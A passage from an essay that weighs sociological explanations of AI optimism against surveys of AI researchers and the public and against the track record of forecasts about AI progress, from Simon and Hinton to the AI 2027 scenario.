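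People also leave AI companies. In September 2026, Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reported that Bilal Chughtai had resigned from his safety research job at Google DeepMind because he feared catastrophe, and that Josh Engels had left the company's AGI safety team for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. If the most worried people keep leaving, those who remain will seem more hopeful, again without anyone having changed his mind. Selection also affects the critics. Someone who comes to think AI is overrated probably won't write a book about it unless he is very sure, and a publisher may not want the book if he isn't.

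### The same explanation for opposite beliefs

If an explanation of a belief works equally well whether the belief is true or false, it can't help anyone decide which it is. A good example comes from the British mathematician James Lighthill's 1973 review of AI research for the Science Research Council, which funded much of that research in Britain. His report was highly critical, and deep funding cuts followed. In it he mentioned a theory that men do creative work, including pure science, to make up for being unable to give birth. If so, he observed, building robots would be the ideal compensation. He called the theory highly uncertain, but thought it fitted the robots of the time, which played games and stacked bricks as children do.

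The theory would explain why men try to build robots, but it has no bearing on whether the robots will work. It would fit the failures of 1973 and a great success 50 years later equally well. It also applies to Lighthill, whose own field was the mathematics of fluids. His serious argument was that the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively as a problem gets bigger, so methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones. Other scientists could test this, and it was a real obstacle for the programs of the 1970s. Later researchers presumably had much the same motives, but they made progress, largely with systems that learn from data.

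In September 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called the view of people who fear AI "a doomsday cult" with no basis in technical reality (Townhall, 2026). He blamed effective altruism, which he said dominates the AI companies, and argued that its followers had been predicting the end of humanity since the early 2000s, before the technology existed. Farrell and Becker make the same argument about timing against people who expect AI to save the world.

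Sankar needs separate explanations for optimism and fear about AI. The Blaze's *'Don't be evil' may be dead, but 'don't be Frankenstein' is alive* (2026) quotes a 2025 interview in which he said that secular people in Silicon Valley were filling a "God-shaped hole" with AGI, and that transhumanists believe what they wish were true. Wishful thinking could explain why someone expects to live forever, but it doesn't explain well why someone expects to be killed. He attributes a different motive to the fearful. According to Free Press Journal, he accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.

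By October Sankar was again applying the diagnosis to optimists. Outlook India's *AI Researchers Have Started Smoking, Believing AI Will Cure Cancer* reports his claim that many researchers now smoke to show one another how sure they are of a cure. The article gives no names or numbers. If the claim is true, it is evidence that these researchers are sincere and rather reckless. They may also be performing for one another, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. Sankar added that prophets of doom and prophets of utopia both leave ordinary people with no say in what happens. That is a reason to dislike both beliefs, but it doesn't show that either is false.

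The comparison with religion may be fair to both groups. Their members talk about immortality and the end of the world, and some have arranged their lives around these ideas. But they would talk this way whether AI was about to cure cancer, kill everyone or fall short of expectations, so the resemblance isn't evidence for any of these outcomes. Graves notes that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and that people can tell them apart only by examining their arguments and results.

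Sankar himself told his interviewer that AI could create more jobs and make America's next 250 years as amazing as the last. His company sells AI software, so a critic could explain this forecast by his salary as easily as Sankar explains other people's by religion. Neither explanation is evidence of how many jobs AI will create.

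## Who shares the optimism and who does not

The expectation that AI will do great good is harder to attribute to one subculture if researchers in dozens of countries, most of whom have probably never visited LessWrong, share it. Several teams have surveyed AI researchers, and some compared the answers with those of the general public.

The largest of these surveys, from University College London, collected answers from 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

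The 87% includes researchers who expect as much harm as good, so it shows that few AI researchers are pessimists, but not how many are techno-optimists.

The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the team analysed answers from only about 4% of those invited. Hopeful researchers may have been more likely to reply, but they would have had to be about five times as likely as the others for a true figure of 57% to appear as 87%.

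The two samples also differ in geography. A quarter of the researchers worked in the United States and only 11% in Britain, while the public sample was entirely British. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between the views of researchers in Britain and those elsewhere, so geography probably doesn't explain the gap. They still warn readers not to treat the comparison between the two samples as precise.

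### Similar fears, different hopes

Researchers and the public worry about much the same things. From a list of possible harms, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. They differed on the fourth, where the public chose worse customer service and the researchers chose less contact between people.

Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern among 2,352 scientists at American institutions who had published on AI. Only about half were computer scientists. The others used or studied AI in fields such as medicine, engineering and economics. The scientists rated how likely AI was to have various effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain), and Bao compared their average ratings with those of a national sample of Americans.

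| Possible effect of AI | Scientists, 2022 | US public, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve individuals' health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Help fight terrorism | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Displace workers | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Worsen social inequalities | 4.5 | 4.3 |

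The scientists rated every benefit higher than the public did, but the two groups hardly differed on the risks. These averages offer little support to critics who suggest that enthusiasm blinds AI researchers to harm.

Bao then grouped people statistically by their pattern of answers. The largest group of scientists, 41%, was ambivalent, expecting both large benefits and large risks. Another 23% expected large benefits and smaller risks, 21% expected the reverse, and the rest had weaker views. Among the public, Bao found no group that expected large benefits and small risks. The sizes of some groups depend on how the analyst defines them. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a later article by Bao and two co-authors, also on 2,352 scientists, in which only 9.5% were sceptical, though the ambivalent share was again 41%.

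Only 8% of the scientists Bao contacted took part, and the public was surveyed two years before they were. But the scientists replied in March and April 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so excitement over chatbots can't explain their hopes. Many scientists expect AI to bring both large benefits and large harms, and which they talk about may depend on temperament or on who is asking. This ambivalence makes it less puzzling that the rationalists and neighbouring communities produced both hopeful and frightened people.

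### Divisions within the profession

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) reported a wider gap. The American polling organisation surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a very or somewhat positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

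Pew looked for its experts among authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* mocked this choice and likened the experts to a man selling health tonic. The joke is a little unfair, since some of the conferences dealt with policy, ethics and social science. But nobody has a full list of AI experts to check the sample against, so Pew says its figures represent only the people who replied.

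Among the experts, 63% of men expected a positive effect, compared with 36% of women. From these figures, about three-quarters of the experts appear to have been men, so part of the gap between experts and the public comes from comparing a mostly male group with a balanced one. If half the experts had been women, and the views of each sex had stayed the same, about 50% of experts would have been positive instead of 56%, and the gap would have shrunk from 39 percentage points to about 33. Even the female experts were three times as likely to be positive as American women in general.

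Bao found that more conservative scientists tended to see greater benefits and smaller risks in AI, and that the sceptical scientists were the most liberal group. Two people with the same technical knowledge may judge AI differently because they trust markets or governments to different degrees.

If financial interest produced the optimism, people who work for companies should be more hopeful than people at universities. The evidence is mixed. In Pew's survey, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Yet they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry, by 7% to 4%, and job losses, by 9% to 7%. Perhaps they hear more of the hype. These comparisons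 mostly concern worries and trust, so they don't show whether being paid by an AI company makes people expect more cures.

### Is human-level AI coming?

The boldest predictions depend on AI becoming at least as capable as people, and researchers disagree about whether it will. In the London survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither answer. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, so some respondents may have pictured a good general assistant and others something like Amodei's "country of geniuses".

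Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. But they were also more likely to name existential risk (the danger of an irreversible catastrophe for humanity) or the control of AI as their main worry (5% against 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

For its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked a more specific question, which was whether scaling up current approaches (training similar systems with more data and computing power) would produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

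This result is compatible with the 51%. A researcher can believe that AGI will certainly come one day but will take new ideas, which is roughly Hassabis's position. The question also becomes harder to interpret as the field changes. The respondents answered by early 2025 at the latest, and a system that combines a larger language model with a new training method could count as either a scaled-up version of current approaches or something new. The 76% is good evidence that most of these researchers did not expect AGI from size alone, but weaker evidence about when, or whether, they expected it.

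O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%, while existential risk made up just over 3%. The team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, rather than as a future superintelligence.

That conclusion goes further than the question allows. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity may still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. The team also put related answers, such as losing control of AI or building superintelligence, into separate categories. Adding them would raise the 3% to about 12% at most. Team member Jack Stilgoe is among the critics whom Prospect quoted, so the team had a position in this dispute too. The figures still show how poorly the most frightened voices represent what researchers worry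 about day to day.

### The certainty trough

O'Donovan and colleagues expected the researchers closest to AI to be less sure about it than people slightly further away. The idea comes from the sociology of technology, where MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, rejected the view that people trust a technology more the better they know it.

Donald MacKenzie had earlier studied how engineers built guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The people who produce the knowledge behind a technology are often unsure of it, because they know which tests went badly and which assumptions nobody has checked. Managers committed to the technology and customers who rely on it are one step removed. They mostly see finished results and tend to be the most confident. People who distrust the institution or prefer a rival technology are further away, and they have strong doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern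 a trough because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology dips in the middle.

In the case of AI, the trough would include investors such as Andreessen and the government officials who, by Farrell's account, expected something like the Singularity soon. If the pattern holds, public debate will sound more certain than discussion inside the laboratories, because investors and officials speak in public more often than engineers do. This would make the sociological critique more precise by attributing the overconfidence to the technology's promoters and not to most engineers.

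O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment". They found that researchers hold a much wider range of views than the public debate suggests. But a wide range of views doesn't show that individual researchers are uncertain, because half of a group could be sure that AGI is coming and the other half sure that it isn't. The 25% who neither agreed nor disagreed that AGI is inevitable are better evidence of doubt, though some of them may have just disliked an undefined term. To test for a trough, the team would also have needed to ask investors and managers the same questions.

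It is also hard to say who is closest to AI. More than three-quarters of the London respondents worked at universities or research organisations, but a few companies build the most advanced systems. A professor who studies the mathematics of learning may understand why these systems fail but not know what the next one can do. Company heads such as Amodei and Hassabis are just as hard to place, because they trained as scientists and now have to persuade investors, which makes them both producers and promoters.

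Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed scientists who build computer models of the climate, and found that producers and users were hard to tell apart, partly because people at several sites contributed to the same models. She also questioned the assumption that producers are the best judges of their own work, because some users noticed shortcomings that the modellers had missed. Something similar could easily happen with AI in medicine, where the programmers of a diagnostic tool know its average error rate, but a nurse may be the first to notice that it fails on patients who can't lie still.

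### Hope outside the laboratories

Optimism about AI is not confined to technical people or to the American West Coast. According to PC Gamer's summary of Stanford University's 2026 report on AI, optimism is highest in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, while Americans are particularly sceptical. Yet most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States. The Californian Ideology is a poor explanation for this pattern. People in Southeast Asia may have seen new technology arrive along with rising incomes, and so have reason to welcome more of it.

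Even Americans sound more hopeful when the question concerns science. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% of them at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% that it would make life worse. Only 17% were hopeful in Pew's survey, but it asked about the whole country, which may remind people of layoffs, whereas "science and technology" may make them think of new medicines. In the Wisconsin survey, 69.5% also expected harmful unintended outcomes, so many of the hopeful Americans seem to be ambivalent, as Bao's scientists were.

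Researchers are still consistently more hopeful than the public. A German team led from RWTH Aachen University asked experts and members of the public to judge 71 imagined developments of the next decade, from computer tutors to machines that destroy humanity. The experts were more optimistic and gave more weight to benefits than to risks, according to PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*.

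But scientists have also been more hopeful than the public about other new technologies. O'Donovan and colleagues point to earlier surveys on nanotechnology, which works with matter at the scale of molecules, and synthetic biology, which redesigns living things. In both cases, the public saw higher risks and lower benefits than the scientists did. So a critic may not need the Singularity or the TESCREAL ideologies to explain the gap over AI. People who spend their careers on a technology tend to like it, partly because those who like it are more likely to choose that work.

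Professions can also differ about the same technology. Bao describes a study of nanotechnology by Bertoldo and colleagues, in which physicists and chemists thought the benefits clearly outweighed the risks, while toxicologists, life scientists and social scientists thought the two were about equal. Chemists focus on what a new material can do, whereas toxicologists spend their careers studying how such materials affect the body. We might expect a similar difference over AI between the people who build it and the doctors or teachers who have to deal with its mistakes. This is a guess based on one other technology, and AI may be different because it could also spare doctors and teachers a lot of paperwork.

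Many AI researchers attribute the gap to the public not understanding AI. University College London's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the fuller report on the London survey, calls this a "deficit model" of the public. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, disputes it in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* She argues that people have nuanced views about what AI will do to society and don't need technical knowledge to form them. For example, someone who doesn't know how a piece of software works can still judge whether a welfare office should use it to decide who gets benefits.

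Under the deficit model, researchers attribute the public's doubts about AI to a lack of knowledge. Sociological critics make a similar argument about the researchers, attributing their optimism to the people they associate with.

### How much good do they expect?

Expecting AI to have a "somewhat positive" effect on the United States over 20 years is a much weaker view than expecting it to solve most of the world's large problems. Someone who thinks AI will shorten queues and improve weather forecasts could hold the first view and reject the second. The share of Pew's experts who are techno-optimists in the stronger sense can't be much above 56%, and it may be far lower. One researcher in the London survey complained that AI was helping with intellectual tasks, when the researcher wanted a machine to do the laundry "or otherwise solve world problems like war and climate".

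Loose summaries can make experts sound more hopeful than they are. PC Gamer, citing the Stanford document, reports that 73% of experts believe AI will be beneficial for jobs, but Pew had asked about AI's effect on *how people do their jobs*. When Pew asked about the number of jobs, 39% of the same experts expected fewer over the next 20 years.

Most of the respondents also know more about AI than about the problems it is supposed to solve. The opinion of someone who runs clinical trials should count for more than theirs on Amodei's medical predictions, and so should the opinion of an economist who has worked in Africa on his hopes for growth there.

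The gap between researchers and the public also does not show which side is right. The accuracy of a group's past forecasts is a better guide to its judgement than its present mood. The two groups may disagree less than they seem to, because a researcher who expects to gain from AI and a cashier who expects to lose from it could both be right. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and 43% of the public expected it to harm them. About three-quarters of each group expected AI to leave fewer jobs for cashiers.

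## Whose predictions about AI have come true

If the technical community's culture made it optimistic regardless of the facts, its members should make less accurate forecasts about AI than outsiders do. To check this, it helps to separate forecasts of what AI will be able to do from forecasts of what it will change. Someone can correctly predict that a program will read X-rays well and still be wrong to expect hospitals to need fewer radiologists.

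### Two famous mistakes

Herbert Simon, who helped found AI research and later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 no machine came close. In the late 1950s he had also predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, about four times as long after the prediction as Simon expected. He had inside knowledge, since he had co-written one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, but he assumed that success on well-defined problems would soon extend to less well-defined ones.

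The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked that assumption in the same year, in a paper that compared AI with alchemy. He was an outsider, and for decades his prediction that the programs of the time would stall looked broadly right. He was less accurate on details such as computer chess, which he had scorned before a chess program beat him in 1967. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his criticism among its five case studies, alongside forecasts by insiders such as Kurzweil.

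In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks the prediction as missed. Hinton had combined a forecast about software with advice about a profession. Radiologists also choose which scans to order, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures, so a program that read every image better than they did would not have made them redundant. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

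People remember these two predictions partly because they failed so badly. A fairer test would include the forecasts that nobody quotes.

### Ninety-five old forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled by searching the literature. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, taking the midpoint when the author had given a range.

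Predicted dates were often 50 years apart. The most common prediction was a date about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 fell 16 to 25 years after the author made them. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. A date 20 years away is convenient for researchers because it makes their work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their careers.

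Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, which critics could cite as proof that insiders know nothing special. In *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, AI Impacts traced the error to a misread spreadsheet. The column thought to identify experts recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong has since re-sorted the forecasts by who made them.

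| Who made the forecast | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These groups differ in the direction that sociological critics would expect. AGI researchers resembled futurists more than they resembled other AI researchers. But the numbers are small, and selection could explain the pattern as well as culture could. The table also can't show which group is right, because many of the predicted dates haven't arrived.

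AI researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence have recently moved closer, although the favourite prediction has always been that it is 20 years away. In 2016, researchers gave it an even chance by 2061, and in late 2024 an even chance by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

### Do people expect AI just in time to save them?

Kevin Kelly, who coined the term thinkism, also named the Maes-Garreau law after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people expect wonderful technologies to arrive just before they themselves would die. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the idea began when Maes collected public predictions that people would upload their minds into computers and compared the dates with the year each forecaster would turn 70. A colleague said the dates matched in every case, but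 nobody kept the data.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 forecasts of human-level AI for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About a fifth would have fallen in that ten-year window if the dates had been spread evenly over half a century. AI Impacts used a later version of the data to test whether older forecasters expected AI much sooner than younger ones, as the law implies. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

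This is good evidence against one form of wishful thinking. It doesn't rule out others, because someone who hopes that AI will save his life could predict any date before his death, not just the last possible moment. In his own small search, Kelly found that many people expected the Singularity within their lifetimes. AI Impacts points out that the law may hold better for uploading, which would save a person from death more directly than human-level AI.

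AI Impacts suggests also testing whether people who expect AI to do good expect it to come soon. Daniel Kokotajlo is a counterexample, though a single case can't settle the question. In November 2026 he moved his forecast of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, forward to 2027, and wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry" (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

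### Who saw the test scores coming

Forecasts of AI's scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, are much easier to grade than forecasts of human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and the others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The answers to 38 of the 172 questions are now known, and four of those 38 concern AI's performance on difficult tests.

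| What AI achieved | Chance that experts gave it | Chance that superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

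Both groups thought all four results unlikely, but the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together makes the full set about 65 times as likely on the experts' numbers as on the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the experts' advantage, because multiplying treats the results as independent, when the same improvement in language models raised all four scores. Still, the experts expected too little progress, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders exaggerate whatever the facts are.

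The experts were also more hopeful than the superforecasters about green technology, but there they were wrong. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

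Over all the settled questions, experts and outsiders were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple formula that extended the existing trend. Experts who are always more hopeful than outsiders will seem to predict better when a technology does well and worse when it doesn't, so their better results on AI are weaker evidence of special insight than they first appear. The questions also involved different kinds of work. Engineers can raise a test score by changing a program, while capturing more carbon dioxide requires somebody to build and pay for machines, and curing diseases involves both kinds of work.

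The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts has also underestimated AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems on a programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. New models passed the 2026 figure after the survey closed. The economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists on the panel gave similar forecasts, while the public expected less progress in about 70% of the comparable cases, according to a summary of the institute's work. If belief in rapid progress came from Silicon Valley's culture, the economists should have disagreed with the industry staff more than they did.

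Forecasters have sometimes expected too much of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey in which they overestimated progress on some measures. For example, they expected AI to solve 88% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by the end of 2025, but the best system solved 81%. But they underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so they are likely to be further off than others when progress is slower than expected.

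### The company heads' record

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, though only slightly. When a company head promises something in six months, he advises expecting it in six to 18. Todd is hardly neutral, since he founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, but he also graded his own forecasts and found that he had underestimated progress too.

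AI Forecast Ledger is much harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five of the 11 predictions it follows and judged only one of them correct, that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. Besides Hinton's remark about radiologists, the misses were:

- Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
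- Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average, and five cases are too few for a success rate to mean much. Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce. *2025 in AI predictions*, a longer list of graded forecasts, calls Musk's prediction "mostly false" but notes that it is hard to judge because AI is much better at some things than at others. Forecasters who grade themselves also admit many errors. State of AI Report (2026) rated two of its ten forecasts from the year before as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

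Todd's assessment and the ledger conflict less than they seem to. If AI does what a company head promised, but a year late, the ledger records a miss, while Todd considers the forecast fairly good. The delay hardly matters to someone deciding whether to learn programming, but it matters a great deal to someone with a fatal disease. Under Todd's rule, the five to ten years in Amodei's medical forecast could become 15 to 30. The real delay might well be longer, because Todd derived his rule from progress in software.

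Few of the predictions that heads of AI companies have made about medicine can be checked yet. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs, would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. A year later he expected the trials by the end of 2026. The delay is modest, but it concerns only the start of testing. The cures Amodei promised are not due until the 2030s.

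### The scenario called AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but thought superintelligence was somewhat more likely than not to arrive later. Their forecast is unusually easy to check because it includes numbers.

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. For each measure, they divided the actual pace of change by the predicted pace. Overall, progress was at about 0.65 of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.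 Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted.

The overall figure depends on how the measures are combined. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 0.75, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which made their record look worse. They had also published a chart with an error, so AI's progress on longer coding tasks was slightly ahead of what their model had implied but well behind the line on the chart. In July 2026 they revised the overall estimate to about 0.75.

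The verdict changed again after METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November. METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution to its own progress five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of so large a contribution below 4%. They now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down.

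These forecasters moved their dates later when progress in 2025 disappointed them and earlier when the METR report appeared, as people who respond to evidence should. But their model was badly wrong in November, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence that changed their minds. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which redacted the most important data, saying it would help competitors. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

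In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks. They often measure AI by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI completes at a given success rate. Naam looked instead at data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own researchers had given to AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, and those from the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 100 times as long.

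Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, whereas a researcher may not know exactly what she wants until she sees a first attempt. Naam's figures don't refute METR's, since an AI that reliably did only short tasks could still speed up research if it did thousands of them. But they make it harder to believe that AI will replace whole research teams within a year. If high benchmark scores don't carry over well to the daily work of an AI company, there is less reason to expect them to carry over to a hospital, where much less of the work involves software.

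### Good at technology, worse at everything else

Kokotajlo owes much of his reputation to "What 2026 Looks Like", his 2021 post, written the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander claimed that "he got it all right" but admitted several exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China almost two years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he expected.

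Nardo (2026), writing from inside the same community, finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's post mostly held up, while those about politics, international relations and culture mostly failed. Kokotajlo foresaw that programs that predict text would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, and then agents. Nardo thinks the community did well by extrapolating trends on graphs and taking the results seriously even when they sounded like science fiction, but that this method often doesn't work for politics.

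Insiders who rely on graphs can also expect too little. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, estimated when companies could afford enough computing power to build AI that would transform the economy. According to a review by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she expected better methods to make AI training about 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the rate she expected and 243-fold at the actual rate. She had relied mainly on one paper about an easy image-recognition task, where most of the improvements had already been made.

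In the last few years insiders have often underestimated what AI would be able to do, and outsiders have underestimated it more, so the record doesn't fit a culture that simply exaggerates. Insiders have been wrong most consistently about professions, governments and economies, where predictions most need outside expertise. Techno-optimism consists largely of predictions about these subjects.

### Cheap laptops and large neural networks

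An outsider in 2006 could have compared two groups of technologists with equally strong convictions. One of them, One Laptop per Child, wanted to give every poor child in the world a cheap computer. Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, had announced the project in 2005 and hoped to distribute more than 100 million laptops within a few years. He took his ideas about education from his MIT colleague Seymour Papert, who believed that children learn best by building things and that a computer lets them do so with little formal teaching.

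A small group of researchers, including Hinton in Toronto, believed that neural networks would learn to see and understand language with enough data and computing power. Similar predictions already had a poor record. In 1958 The New York Times reported the US Navy's expectation that an early neural network would lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. In 1969 Papert and Marvin Minsky proved that the simplest networks couldn't solve certain easy problems, and many researchers abandoned the field. In 2006 most AI researchers still preferred other methods.

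Peru was the laptop project's largest customer, buying nearly a million machines. Economists led by Julián Cristia of the Inter-American Development Bank compared more than 300 rural primary schools, some of which had received laptops after a random draw. In those schools, computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18. After 15 months, their pupils used computers far more than pupils in the other schools but were no better at mathematics or language. They did slightly better on some tests of general reasoning.

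Cristia and colleagues later followed pupils from 531 schools for ten years, in case the benefits were slow to appear. They found no significant improvement in school results, and the pupils were no more likely to finish secondary school or go to university. The pupils were better at using computers, but the gains in reasoning had disappeared. Their teachers had received some training but seldom used the laptops in class.

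The neural network researchers did much better. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, entered a network in ImageNet, a competition to recognise objects in photographs. It made errors on about 15% of the images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, including McCandlish and Amodei, measured how language models improve with scale. They used a quantity called loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next piece of text. Across a huge range of sizes, the loss *L* fell with the computing power *C* used in training roughly as

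L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power reduces the loss by about 11%, since 10 to the power −0.05 is about 0.89. The pattern was regular enough for OpenAI to use small models to predict how much better large ones would be. GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many adjustable parameters as its predecessor, stayed close to the predicted curve.

Few of the features that sociological critics point to would have helped anyone choose between the laptop project and the neural network researchers in 2006. Each group had a charismatic leader, a university base and a long-held faith that most experts in its field did not share. Google gave money to the laptop project and later bought a company that Hinton had founded. Anyone judging by prestige would have chosen the wrong group, because Kofi Annan, then head of the United Nations, had helped to unveil the laptop, while neural network researchers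 struggled to get their papers published. Papert backed the laptops and had helped to discredit neural networks.

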